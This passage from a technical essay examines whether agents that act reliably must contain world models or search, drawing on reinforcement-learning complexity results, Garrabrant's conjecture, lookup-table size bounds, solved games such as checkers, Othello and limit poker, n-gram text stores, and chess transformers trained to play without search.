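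Two later papers measure complexity with circuits that have a fixed number of layers and polynomially many gates. *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) begins with an environment whose state is a row of *n* binary digits. Each action flips two digits, and the agent earns a reward when all of them are 0. A shallow circuit can compute what each action does. But whether the agent can ever earn a reward depends on whether the number of 1s is even, which no shallow circuit of polynomial size can compute. The best Q-function is therefore too complex for such circuits. The paper extends this result to a broader class of environments, again without relying on an unproved assumption.

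Their theorems concern the values of actions, though, and an agent may not need those. The environment with *n* digits has a simple policy even though its value function is complex. The agent can flip any two 1s until none are left. If the number of 1s is odd, it will never earn any reward, but neither would any other agent.

In *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, Feng and Zhong (2023) treat policies and values separately. In one class of environments, which again encodes 3SAT, shallow circuits can compute the dynamics and rewards, but computing the best policy and computing its value are both NP-complete. In another class, shallow circuits can also compute the best policy, but computing its value is P-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that ordinary programs can solve in polynomial time. Theorists doubt that shallow circuits of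 polynomial size can solve such problems.

Feng and Zhong suggest a possible hierarchy in which the model of the environment is easiest to represent, then the policy, then the value. This order can't hold everywhere because, as Dong and colleagues point out, an environment may contain complicated features that have no effect on reward. A model has to describe these features, while a policy can ignore them, much as Blockhead ignores most of the arrangement of the blocks.

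### Random environments and simulated robots

Researchers built all of these environments while looking for hard cases. To test whether such cases also arise by chance, Dong and colleagues generated environments at random. The state was again a number between 0 and 1, there were two actions, the dynamics had at most four pieces, and each run lasted ten steps. Of 1,000 environments generated uniformly at random, 8.6% had a best policy with more than 100 pieces. When they used a method designed to make the dynamics fluctuate more, 68.7% of the environments had a best policy with more than 1,000 pieces.

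They then trained agents on one of these environments, whose best policy has 765 pieces and whose Q-function has about 40,000. DQN, a standard method that trains a network to estimate the Q-function, failed to come close to the best reward even with 16,384 hidden units and a million training runs. Adding three steps of look-ahead in a learned model of the environment raised the reward to nearly the best possible. Dong and colleagues blame DQN's failure on the network's limited capacity. This is plausible for the Q-function, since a network with one hidden layer of that width can have at most 16,385 pieces. But that is more than enough for a policy with 765 pieces, so the experiment doesn't show that a reactive policy of that size would have failed.

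The evidence from more realistic tasks is weaker. Zhu and colleagues trained small networks to reproduce the dynamics, rewards and Q-function for each of five simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The error was consistently largest for the Q-function. But the Q-functions were estimates from a trained agent, and the comparison didn't include policies.

Dong and colleagues added four steps of look-ahead to agents trained on MuJoCo tasks. This helped considerably with a simulated humanoid but made little difference in simpler environments. They also tried harder tasks, including turning a cube in a robot hand and moving objects with a robot arm, and found none whose best Q-function was too complex for a sufficiently large network. With enough training data, networks alone matched the best known performance on these tasks. Look-ahead reduced the data they needed but didn't improve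 the final result.

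## What reliable behaviour reveals about internal structure

With enough training data, the networks that Dong and colleagues tested on simulated robots did as well without look-ahead as with it, so someone who saw only the final scores couldn't tell which agents looked ahead. But those scores come from a few narrow tasks, and success across a very wide range of situations might reveal more about internal structure.

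### A search that happened earlier

In 2019 Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of agents, asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. One definition he suggested for such an architecture was a system that has a goal and a model of the world, and searches its possible outputs for one that the model predicts will lead to the goal. He admitted the question was vague, and said the difficulty was finding definitions that made the answer "yes" without making it trivial.

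A giant lookup table could behave like an agent without searching, which makes it an apparent counterexample to the claim that agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. Garrabrant replied that the only way to obtain such a table might be to use an agent-like architecture to find it. A short program that prints every possible table doesn't avoid this, since somebody still has to pick out a good one. His fuller conjecture is that any agent-like program has agent-like architecture in the program itself, in its causal history, or in the process that drew the observer's attention to it.

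The noughts-and-crosses table made by recording a search program's moves fits this conjecture, because the program searched even though the table doesn't. A table could also arise by chance, but McDermott points out that almost all possible tables would print gibberish.

In the discussion, somebody raised the Sphex wasp, which repeats the same routine whenever it meets the same stimulus. If evolution counts as part of the agent, the search happened through natural selection among the wasp's ancestors. But if any process that yields information about outcomes counts as search, the conjecture is almost guaranteed to be true and we learn little from it. Garrabrant wanted his definition to include evolution, though he suspected that evolution alone couldn't produce behaviour much more agent-like than the wasp's.

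Trained networks raise the same difficulty. Hubinger and colleagues point out that training is a search over parameters, so every trained network has a search in its history. A network that became a compressed reactive policy would satisfy Garrabrant's conjecture just as well as one that searches. Even if the conjecture is right, an observer can't conclude that a policy searches while it runs.

The details of McDermott's automatic procedure for turning a model of a mind into a table make this easier to see. He starts with a model of Block's Aunt Bertha that repeatedly reads a message, replies using a store of beliefs and updates the store. The procedure then transforms the program one step at a time:

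1. It adds a countdown, so that the conversation must end within an hour.
2. Wherever the program reads a message, the procedure creates a separate branch for every message the judge could type.
3. Within each branch, the message and the beliefs are now fixed. The procedure therefore runs the reply code in advance, draws any random numbers the code needs, and keeps only the reply and the updated beliefs.
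4. It does the same for the next message in every branch, until no time is left.
5. It rearranges the branches into one long list, in which each test checks the whole conversation so far.

The original program stores the name of Aunt Bertha's husband, Herb, once. In the finished lookup table, "Herb" appears in a huge number of separate replies, and no store of beliefs remains. McDermott asks at which step the program stops being intelligent, and finds no plausible answer.

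The step at which the program stops searching is much easier to find. If the original compares several possible replies before choosing one, the third step makes that comparison while building the table and keeps only the chosen reply. As with the recorded noughts-and-crosses program, the replies stay the same, so we can't tell from them whether the program searches during the conversation.

McDermott doesn't allow people to build the table by acting out every conversation. An actor who answered the judge directly would clearly be cheating. So would a crowd of actors who recorded replies to every possible next message just before the judge typed one. They could work further and further ahead until they had recorded the whole tree, but he sees no point at which the longer delay would make this legitimate. The automatic procedure avoids the problem because it involves no actors.

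He also argues that a strategy tree doesn't show how a machine works. Almost any complex program that runs for an hour passes through a series of states without repeating one, so a diagram of its possible states is also a tree. About 58,000 bits, or seven kilobytes, are enough to label the current node in a tree with 10^17,500 nodes, and those bits could be the working memory of an ordinary program. The diagram shows which state follows which, but not whether the machine looks up the next state or calculates it.

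### Robustness and a limit on length

In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), John Wentworth conjectured that a system which steers distant parts of the world into a small set of their possible states probably contains a world model and a search process. In the comments, Alex Flint suggested a counterexample, a computer with neither a model nor a planner that waits a day and then uses a software flaw to take over other computers. Adam Jermyn objected that it would succeed only until someone fixed the flaw, whereas a planner could look for another. Wentworth said he had meant to require robust steering.

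Flint's example of a computer that builds robots is harder to dismiss. Every day the computer makes more copies of the robots that performed best the day before. The robots follow simple rules, and it is difficult to say where the system's model or planning is. Suppose the computer instead learns to predict how well a robot's rules will work, then searches for rules that it predicts will work well. It now has a clear model and planner, but Flint introduced the change only to make the process faster.

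In 2024 Alex Altair proposed a way to make the question mathematical. He runs each policy π in every environment of some class for *t* steps and gives it an overall performance score. He keeps the policies that score at least *r* and whose descriptions are no longer than *n*:

$$\mathrm{POL}(t,r,n)=\{\pi : \mathrm{perf}(\pi,t)\ge r,\ \mathrm{len}(\pi)\le n\}.$$

The length limit *n* is meant to exclude lookup tables, which soon exceed any fixed *n*, but it must be large enough to allow at least one real agent. Altair then imagines a measure of agent-like structure, from 0 for a table to 1 for an ideal agent. He would like to prove that the policies within the limit must score close to 1 as the runs get longer and performance approaches the ideal.

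Altair doesn't call this a conjecture yet, because he has not defined the measure of structure. He says he would be just as excited by a proof that a policy with no agent-like structure can perform robustly.

Altair gives the example of a maze without loops, where an agent that always keeps to the left wall will reach the end. He uses it to argue that the environments must be diverse. But the wall-following rule is likely to be shorter than a program that searches the maze, so lowering the length limit *n* would exclude the search program first. A length limit that rules out lookup tables will still allow any compressed reactive policy that is shorter than the agent it must allow.

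The choice of environments therefore matters. Jonsson and Backstrom's 3SAT environments, for example, probably have no policy that is small, fast and reliable. If a small program succeeded reliably there as the formulas grew, an observer could infer that it sometimes computes for a very long time before acting. Search would be the obvious explanation, though their theorem doesn't exclude other slow methods.

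### How short a table can be

Altair's filter relies on tables being long. In 2025 his former teammate Alfred Harwood calculated exactly how short a table can be with the best possible code. For a table of 100 inputs and outputs, his result gives the earlier figure of about 1,530 bits.

Suppose the table has *m* entries, counting inputs and outputs separately. String *i* appears *n*ᵢ times, and the code replaces it with a codeword of *l*ᵢ bits, so the table takes up Σ *n*ᵢ*l*ᵢ bits. The codewords can't all be short. If a program is to tell where one ends and the next begins, their lengths must satisfy the Kraft–McMillan inequality:

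$$\sum_i 2^{-l_i}\le 1.$$

A code that leaves this sum below 1 wastes space, so Harwood treats the inequality as an equality. Minimising the size of the table under that constraint makes 2^(−*l*ᵢ) proportional to *n*ᵢ. The first set of numbers adds up to 1 and the second to *m*, so 2^(−*l*ᵢ) = *n*ᵢ/*m*. This gives

$$l_i=\log_2\frac{m}{n_i},\qquad L_{\min}=\sum_i n_i\log_2\frac{m}{n_i}.$$

A lookup table can be compressed by giving common strings short codewords and rare ones long codewords. If all *m* strings are different, the codewords still take at least *m* log₂ *m* bits in total, which grows as the table covers more inputs. A program that computes the function has a fixed length, so the table eventually becomes longer than the program.

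Harwood's example is a program of a million bits that seems to add a thousand zeros to whatever it receives. A table needs more than a million bits once it has about 63,000 entries, or 31,500 inputs with their outputs. If the program answers more than about 31,500 different inputs correctly, it can't be a table. An observer has to know the program's length to conclude this. Even then, the program might compute a different function that matches the expected one on every input tested.

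The bound depends on what counts as a table, because Harwood requires a table to store its inputs. A designer can avoid storing them by listing the outputs in order and using each input as a position in the list. For a yes-or-no policy with 20 binary sensors, such a list takes 1,048,576 bits. If half the answers are "yes", Harwood's formula gives about 24 million bits for the same policy. A program of five million bits could therefore be below his bound and still store a separate answer for every case.

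A commenter raised the related problem that a program might first shorten its input, for example by taking a remainder, and then look up the result in a table. The commenter suggested counting the distinct outputs instead, and Harwood agreed that this is the relevant number for ruling out a table anywhere in the program. But a yes-or-no policy has only two distinct outputs, so counting them rules out almost no tables.

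The commenter who had found the line between tables and computation arbitrary saw a spectrum instead. They imagined a program that can check whether *y* is the right answer for *x*, but can only find the answer by trying every possible *y*. Harwood replied that to check an answer, the program must already have calculated it. But the commenter pointed out that someone can test whether a number solves an equation without knowing how to solve it. This program is neither a table nor a direct calculation, since it generates candidates and tests them, as a search does.

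Harwood accepted that hybrids exist, such as a program that calculates a number's last digit and then looks up that digit's square in a table with ten rows. He held that the calculation captures something important about the function because it treats many inputs alike. This seems right, but it shows only that a program much shorter than the full lookup table for the same function must exploit some regularity. Another commenter thought that which algorithm a program uses matters far more than whether it is a table, and Harwood's bound gives no information about which algorithm that is.

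### Loops in finite policies

In *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*, Winter Cross infers something about a policy's structure without knowing the policy's length. Cross assumes that the policy is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. It reads the history and the goal one symbol at a time, changes state according to each symbol, and takes the action assigned to the state it ends in.

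For any single finite environment, a large enough table can come as close as we like to the best possible performance. Cross therefore considers a series of growing environments, each containing the one before. A policy's performance in an environment is the sum of its probabilities of success over every combination of starting state and goal. A table has finitely many entries and takes one default action for everything else. Once the environment outgrows the entries, the table does no better in the new cases than a policy that always takes the default action:

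$$\mathrm{perf}_k(\text{table})\le C+\mathrm{perf}_k(\text{default action}).$$

*k* indexes the environments, and *C* is at most the number of starting conditions in the table. Suppose every goal requires the agent to turn both left and right at least once. A policy that always takes the same action achieves none of these goals, and a table with a thousand entries achieves at most a thousand of them. A policy whose performance keeps growing is therefore neither a constant policy nor a fixed lookup table.

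Every policy above the bound must choose each of at least two actions for infinitely many inputs. Otherwise it could be written as a table with one default action and a finite list of exceptions. A finite automaton that implements the policy can handle infinitely many inputs only by revisiting states, so its diagram must contain a loop for each of the two actions, although the loops may overlap.

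The bound compares only how fast performance grows and ignores constant factors. If a single action, repeated forever, achieved 1% of all goals in every environment, no policy's performance could grow faster than that action's, so the theorem would not apply even to a perfect policy. The theorem is useful only where repeating one action almost never achieves the goal.

The shared feature is weak even where the result applies. An automaton that takes one action when the last symbol is 0 and another when it is 1 already has both loops, without a world model or search. Cross calls the result a starting point, a long way from identifying an agent. A similar result holds for pushdown automata, which have extra memory, and Cross suggests Turing machines as a next step.

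### World models recovered from choices

Cross took the idea for this set-up partly from a theorem with a stronger conclusion. In *General agents need world models*, Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) argue that any agent able to generalise to goals with many steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment. Here "world model" means an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state. The term is ambiguous, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes, and people also use it for video generators and learned simulators.

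The theorem assumes that the agent can see the whole state, that there are finitely many states, that the environment's rules never change, and that every state can be reached from every other. In the slides by Richens, Abel and colleagues, a simple goal consists of some target states and a time to reach them (now, at the next step or eventually). Goals can be combined into a sequence, whose *depth* is the number of sub-goals it contains, or into alternatives, where achieving either one is enough. The agent must come within a fixed margin of the best possible success rate on each goal it receives from a large set.

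A simple example shows how an agent's choices can reveal a probability. Suppose a button lights a lamp with probability 0.3. The agent will press it 100 times, but first it must step left to bet that the lamp will light at most *r* times, or right to bet that it will light more than *r* times. An agent that maximises its chance of winning steps right for every *r* up to 29 and left from 30 onwards. An observer who repeats the question for each *r* can see where the agent switches and estimate the probability as 0.3 without pressing the button.

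A less accurate agent might switch a few places too early or too late. Over 100 presses, the number of times the lamp lights typically varies by about √(100 × 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 4.6, or 0.046 per press. Over 10,000 presses it varies by about 46, or 0.0046 per press, so an agent that stays within the same margin has much less room for error. The general result has the same form. According to *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), an agent that can achieve all goals of depth *n* gives a model with an error of order 1/√*n*. The paper also extends the theorem to agents that choose at random or see only part of the state, and shows that less general agents also contain enough information for a model.

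A short-sighted agent, which cares only about the next step, can behave reliably without an accurate model. Suppose it can go left or right. It will go left if left succeeds with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.2, but it will also go left if the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.5. It only needs to know which action is more likely to succeed, so its choice reveals nothing else about the probabilities.

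For any agent the theorem covers, the observer recovers the model entirely from the agent's choices. If we recorded those choices in a table, the observer would recover the same model from it. The table would also encode all the information needed to simulate the environment, which is what another version of the paper, *General agents contain world models* (2025), concludes about the agent's policy.

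The table would need entries for every goal, and 20 simple goals can form 20^50, or about 10^65, sequences of depth 50. This count, not the theorem, makes the table impractical. The theorem applies equally to tables, compressed reactive policies and policies that search.

*Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers* (2026) finds that in an environment with *n* states and *m* possible actions in each, an optimal policy contains *n* log *m* bits of information about the environment. For an office robot with 400 states and, say, eight actions, that is 400 × 3 = 1,200 bits, exactly the space needed to write down one action for each state. An ordinary state table can therefore hold all of this information, even though using it involves only looking up entries.

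A compressed reactive policy can contain a model too. In the lamp example, the agent could follow the rule "step left if *r* is at least 0.3 times the number of presses, and otherwise step right". The rule contains the right probability, but the agent never simulates a series of presses or compares the results. A planner might instead simulate many series, count how often each bet wins and choose the better one. For 100 presses, a planner that ran enough simulations would make the same choices as the rule, and the observer would recover 0.3 from either.

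An agent can also plan without storing its overall beliefs about the world as one model. In the discussion of Wentworth's article, Flint describes an agent that starts with a rough plan and repeatedly draws a random sample of possible world models. It checks how well each model fits the evidence, then adjusts the plan slightly, giving more weight to the models that fit better. Someone reading the agent's machine code might struggle to separate the modelling from the planning. Flint expects it to arrive at the same plan as an agent that keeps the two apart, though it would generally need more computation.

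## Tables that have actually been built

A lookup table is most practical in a world with fixed rules, a visible state and few surprises. Board games come close, and programmers have stored perfect play for parts of several games.

### Chess endings

An *endgame tablebase* is a state table for chess positions with only a few pieces left. It usually stores each position's result under perfect play rather than the best move. To choose a move, a program looks up the position that each legal move would produce and picks the move with the best result. This is technically a search one move deep, but storing the best move for each position would make it unnecessary.

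Programs fill these tables by working backwards from checkmate, a method called *retrograde analysis*. A position is won if some move leads to a position the opponent loses, and lost if every move leads to a position the opponent wins. The program applies these two rules until no new results appear, and the remaining positions are draws.

Captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, so the smaller tables have to be built first. Pawns can also turn into other pieces, so tables without pawns have to be built before tables with one pawn, and so on. To solve a rook and three pawns against a rook and one pawn, a program has to generate 175 eight-piece tables. If it assumed that pawns always become queens, it would need only eight of these tables, but it would get some positions wrong.

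Eugene Nalimov completed the chess endgame tables for six pieces in 2005 (Haworth, 2005). Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man later completed the first free set for seven pieces, which revoof announced on the chess site Lichess in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. There are about 4.2 × 10^14 legal seven-piece positions and 3.8 × 10^16 eight-piece positions, about 90 times as many, according to Lichess' *Op1*. In January 2026, Kirill Kryukov put the largest single eight-piece ending at 8.7 × 10^13 positions in the forum thread *Tablebase suggestion*, which is about a fifth of the whole seven-piece set.

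Nobody has built all the eight-piece tables, but Marc Bourzutschky has built some, and in 2025 he and Niklas Fiekas began putting them online. Their tables cover positions where a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file, so that neither can promote without a capture. Such a pair can be placed in only 120 ways, compared with 2,256 for two pawns placed freely. Only a capture can break up the pair, so every other move leads to another position of the same kind. These tables hold 5.0 × 10^14 positions, or 1.3% of the eight-piece total, but they cover about half of the eight-piece endings that players reach.

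The partial set of eight-piece chess endgame tables takes up 63 TiB (about 69 terabytes), or 1.1 bits per position. At that rate the full set would need about 5,300 terabytes. Lichess considers full tables "not on the horizon". In May 2026 Koistinen estimated in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator* that computing White's wins alone would take about three years and 150 disks of 24 terabytes each. The estimate assumed five hours per table, which another forum member called far too optimistic.

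### Why checkers needed so few positions

*Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) proved that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. The game has about 5 × 10^20 positions. The researchers built a table for the end of the game and used search to connect it to the starting position.

The table gives the result of every position with up to ten pieces. That is 39 trillion positions, or about one in 13 million of the total. It fits into 237 gigabytes, at 154 positions per byte, or 0.05 bits per position. If wins, losses and draws were equally likely and independent, each result would take log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The table uses about 30 times less space than that, which is possible only because the results are very predictable. A contributor to a Lichess discussion said the seven-piece chess tables also compress well because similar positions often have similar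 outcomes.

An earlier stage of the same work fits this explanation. In *Building the Checkers 10-Piece Endgame Databases*, Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues reported storing 13 trillion positions in 148 gigabytes, or about 88 per byte. They had finished the nine-piece positions and the ten-piece positions with five pieces on each side. The remaining positions all had more pieces on one side, which presumably made the results easier to predict.

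The search from the starting position examined about 10^14 positions, roughly one in five million. The rest could be skipped mainly because, as in noughts and crosses, a player's own choices prevent many positions from arising. A proof that White can avoid losing needs only one good reply to each of Black's possible moves. If each turn offers *b* possible moves and the game lasts *d* turns, this can reduce the number of positions to examine from about *b*^*d* to about *b*^(*d*/2). There are roughly 300 ways to play the first three moves, but the researchers had to solve only 19 of them.

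Captures are compulsory in checkers, so most lines of play soon get down to ten pieces, where the search can stop and use the result stored in the table. Search alone would have needed to examine about 10^21 positions, even on very optimistic assumptions. A table alone would have needed 5 × 10^20 entries, or about 10^18 bytes with excellent compression. In 2007, the two methods were practical only in combination.

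The finished player also combines stored positions with search. It stores only about 10^7 positions from the proof, because the whole proof would have taken many tens of terabytes. When a game leaves the stored part, the program needs about two minutes of search to connect the position to the ten-piece table. It will never lose, but if its opponent makes a losing mistake, the stored proof may not show how to win.

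Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, used the same saving to show that Othello, which has about 10^28 positions, is also a draw. There are 2,958,551 positions with 50 empty squares (treating mirror images as identical), and he found that the results of 2,587 of them would be enough to determine the result of the game. Proving those results required solving 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares. The whole search examined 1.5 × 10^18 positions, about one in seven billion of all Othello positions.

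Takizawa's player uses its table for about the first 24 moves, until 36 squares are empty, then searches for the rest of the game. At two bits per square, the table's 1.5 billion boards would take up only 24 gigabytes. Solving each board required searching about a billion positions on average, and the player has to do similar work during a game.

### A table that plays poker

Poker is harder to put into a table because each player's cards are hidden. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) describes Cepheus, a program first announced in 2015 that plays two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes and a limit on raises. Its table has an entry for each *information set*, which is everything a player knows at a decision: their own cards, the shared cards and the betting so far. This makes it much closer to a history table than the tables for board games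 are. The table stays manageable because a hand of poker is short and the rules limit the betting.

The game has 3.19 × 10^14 information sets. Many are equivalent, for example when two hands differ only in which suit is which, and merging these leaves 1.38 × 10^13. Each table entry holds a few numbers that determine how often to fold, call or raise. With ordinary four-byte numbers, the calculation would have needed 262 terabytes, but Bowling and colleagues used 10.9 terabytes. Compression of about 13 to 1 accounts for most of the saving. Most of the rest probably comes from leaving out a second set of numbers, the average strategy, which the standard method also stores.

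The calculation took 68.5 days on 4,800 processor cores, and Cepheus never searches during a game. Cepheus isn't perfect, but the best possible opponent would gain less than a thousandth of a big blind (the game's basic stake) per hand. Someone who played against it for 70 years, 12 hours a day at 200 hands an hour, could not reliably distinguish it from a perfect player.

Much simpler strategies do almost as well in ordinary play. Hyperborean 2011, a program that used the solution to a simplified version of the game, lost only eight thousandths of a big blind per hand to Cepheus. However, an opponent who knew its strategy and exploited it fully would win 106 thousandths per hand. Matches, even against a nearly perfect opponent, can therefore greatly understate how much a simplified strategy could lose.

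### The distance to chess and Go

The table below compares the number of stored entries with the size of each complete game. For poker, it counts information sets instead of positions. The storage figure for Othello is calculated and covers only the boards.

| Game | Size of the whole game | Stored entries | Storage | Bits per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player limit hold'em | 3.2 × 10^14 | 1.4 × 10^13 | 10.9 TB | 6.3 |
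| Checkers, up to ten pieces | 5 × 10^20 | 3.9 × 10^13 | 237 GB | 0.05 |
| Othello, 36 empty squares | 10^28 | 1.5 × 10^9 | 24 GB | 128 |
| Chess, part of the eight-piece endings | 10^40 to 10^50 | 5.0 × 10^14 | 63 TiB | 1.1 |

The chess estimate comes from *Checkers Is Solved*. At the lower end of the estimate, a table of all chess positions would need 5 × 10^38 bits if it compressed as well as the checkers table. At a terabit per cubic centimetre, the density Shieber used for his more realistic store, it would fill about half the volume of the Earth. At the upper end, it would fill about five billion Earths.

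Go is larger still. Each of the 361 points on its board can be black, white or empty, which allows 3^361, or about 2 × 10^172, arrangements. Some of these are illegal, because every connected group of stones must touch an empty point. But leaving 85 suitably chosen points empty gives each of the other 276 an empty neighbour. Those 276 can then be any mix of black, white and empty, so there are at least 3^276, or about 5 × 10^131, legal positions. Even at one bit each, they would exceed the 3 × 10^123 bits that the surface limit allows for the observable universe. A complete table for Go is therefore physically impossible, not just wildly impractical as it is for chess.

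Tables work, then, when a game has few enough states and its rules never change. These examples are weaker evidence about what to use instead of a table. Schaeffer and Takizawa both used search, but they wanted a proof, which had to account for every move an opponent could make. A compact rule that won nearly every game would not have helped, so they had no reason to look for one. Their work doesn't show that such a rule would fail in chess or Go, let alone outside games. Chess networks that choose moves without explicit search are a more direct test.

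### Trillions of words

Language has no fixed set of positions, so a designer can't list and solve every case. The designer can instead store what people have already written and look up what usually comes next. An *n-gram model* does this with the last *n* − 1 tokens (words or parts of words). It counts how often that sequence occurs in a collection of text and how often each token follows it.

Designers have usually kept *n*, the sequence length, to about five tokens because the number of different sequences grows so quickly with *n*. For 1.4 trillion tokens of text, a table of five-token sequences would take up 28 terabytes. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) removed the limit on *n* by storing the text itself with a *suffix array*, a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in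 the list, so a program can find and count them quickly, however long the phrase is.

The index takes seven bytes per token, two for the token and five for its place in the list. Indexing five trillion tokens therefore takes about 35 terabytes, and the index can give counts for at least 2 × 10^15 different sequences without listing them separately.

The index can be much smaller if the program does more work for each query. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) keeps only every 32nd entry of the sorted list and reconstructs the others from a compressed, rearranged copy of the text. Its index of 46 terabytes of text takes up 20 terabytes. Counting a short phrase takes up to 0.4 seconds, compared with about 0.02 seconds in the original system. The index is used to count and retrieve phrases, but it doesn't predict the next word.

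Liu and colleagues built a program that predicts the next token by finding the longest ending of the prompt that occurs anywhere in its stored text, then counting what follows it. They tested it on passages by human writers, using 360 billion stored tokens. They first removed documents that overlapped heavily with the test passages, because the program could otherwise have copied the answers. Such overlap is common. Xu and colleagues found up to 40% of SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, in text collected from the web. The program predicted 47% of tokens correctly, compared with 29% for a model limited to five-token sequences. When at least 15 tokens matched, it was right more than 75% of the time.

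Such long matches are unusual. The median match was six tokens and the mean about eight, although the passages were up to 1,024 tokens long. Shieber's reasoning about conversations predicts roughly this. A store of 360 billion tokens can distinguish about 2^38 cases. If English carries one bit per character and a token has about four characters, a match should end after nine or ten tokens. Expanding the store to five trillion tokens should lengthen matches by only about one token.

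### When no entry matches

When a pure table would have no answer, Liu and colleagues' program drops tokens from the beginning of the prompt until the rest matches something in the store. For a typical prompt, it treats all texts that end in the same six tokens as the same case.

This rule for handling new cases assumes that recent words matter more than older ones. Unlike merging histories that lead to the same state, it can discard words that still matter, such as the name Pradeep in McDermott's example. Liu and colleagues found that the method was good at finishing long words and common phrases, but not at recalling facts, such as which name should come next.

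The program does not search, since it never compares possible continuations by what they would lead to. It is still a large store, but its fallback rule lets it answer any prompt, including the vast majority that nobody has ever written. The quality of those answers depends on how well the rule fits the language, and adding more text improves them only slowly.

Liu and colleagues also combined the stored text with neural networks by taking a weighted average of their predictions. The largest network, Llama-2 70B, takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, while the index of 360 billion tokens takes up about 2.5 terabytes. Adding the index reduced the network's *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between, from 4.65 to 4.20. But in preliminary experiments on writing longer passages, the combination sometimes did worse than the network alone,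 because the index occasionally predicted an irrelevant token and the network then continued from the mistake.

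## Trained networks that act without explicit search

A complete table for chess would be too large to build, and nobody has written a short list of rules that plays it well. Chess is therefore a good test of whether training can find a compressed reactive policy where people haven't. It is also relevant to Hubinger and colleagues' guess that a strong chess network would need something like a tree search. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind trained networks to play chess without a search program.

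### Copying Stockfish

Stockfish, the strongest chess program, examines many possible continuations before each move. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang et al., 2024) investigates how much of Stockfish's skill a network can reproduce without examining any.

The training data for "Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search" came from 10 million games that people had played on Lichess, which contained about 530 million different positions. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on every legal move in each position and estimated the chance of winning after it. This produced 15.3 billion labels, which would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 24 years.

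The networks are transformers, the design behind current language models. Each takes a board position and one legal move as input, and outputs a probability for each of 128 ranges of winning chance. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for every legal move (about 30 times in a typical position) and plays the one with the highest expected chance of winning. As with an endgame tablebase, this is technically a search one move deep, but the network never receives the position after the move or any later position.

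Ruoss and colleagues trained networks of three sizes and entered them in a tournament with programs that search, including AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and Leela Chess Zero is an open-source project based on the same method. Both combine a network with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which repeatedly follows promising lines of play and evaluates the positions they reach. The ratings use the Elo scale, on which a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of the time. To solve a puzzle, a program had to find every move of the solution.

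| Player | Rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Network, 9 million parameters | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Network, 136 million parameters | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Network, 270 million parameters | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero with search | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Leela Chess Zero with search | 2858 | 99.6% |

The largest network almost matched AlphaZero on the puzzles. However, these ratings imply that it would score only about 9% against the version of Stockfish that labelled its training data. Larger networks did better throughout, but this may not hold beyond a certain size. *CHSM8* (2026), a later paper about a chess network that follows instructions on playing style, rates the same three networks against Stockfish and places the one with 136 million parameters above the one with 270 million, by 2584 to 2505.

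The largest network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level there, but only 2299 against other programs on the site. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the ratings differ because people resign lost games while programs play on, because the two groups rarely meet and so their ratings may not match, and because programs punish tactical mistakes more severely. Strong players who reviewed the games found that most of the losses to programs each came from a single tactical blunder. A short search would often reveal such a blunder.

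Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, object to the word "grandmaster" for these networks. Online ratings run well above those from games played in person, and nobody has tested the networks in long games. Ratings also depend heavily on the opponents. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that Stockfish was rated 3652 in April 2026 on a list that compares chess programs with one another.

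### Help with won games

The network takes only the current board as input, so it can't detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time and make the game a draw. Ruoss and colleagues added a check that assigns any such move a 50% chance of winning.

The network also had trouble finishing winning games. The labels give every forced checkmate a winning chance of 100%, so they don't train the network to prefer a mate in three moves to a mate in five. It could keep switching between winning plans until it drew or even lost. Ruoss and colleagues therefore let Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves whenever the network scored all of them above 99% and Stockfish's own scores agreed. The program that played on Lichess thus used search to help it finish winning games.

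This failure may have more to do with the labels than with the lack of search. A label that recorded the number of moves to checkmate would distinguish a quick win from a slow one.

### Checking for memorised positions

Even at the low estimate of 10^40 chess positions, the largest network has one parameter for every 4 × 10^31 positions, so it can't be a lookup table for the whole game.

The network could still be a table of its training positions, with some rule for everything else, like the text predictor of Liu and colleagues. Recording which of about 30 legal moves is best takes five bits, so the best moves for all the training positions would fit into about 330 megabytes. The network's 270 million parameters take up about 1.1 gigabytes at four bytes each, so its size doesn't rule out that it memorised those moves.

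Its results on new positions are better evidence. In ordinary test games, 14.7% of positions also appeared in the training data, mostly because people play the same openings. But only 1.33% of the 10,000 puzzles began from a position in the training data. The network may have memorised the answers to those, but it also solved more than 9,400 others.

Ruoss and colleagues saw memorisation when they trained on only 10,000 games. Networks with seven million or more parameters kept improving on the training positions while getting worse on new ones. This stopped happening with larger sets of games. Variety also helped, as a small network solved 83% of puzzles when it trained on positions that were all equally likely to come up, but only 50% when common openings came up as often as they do in real games.

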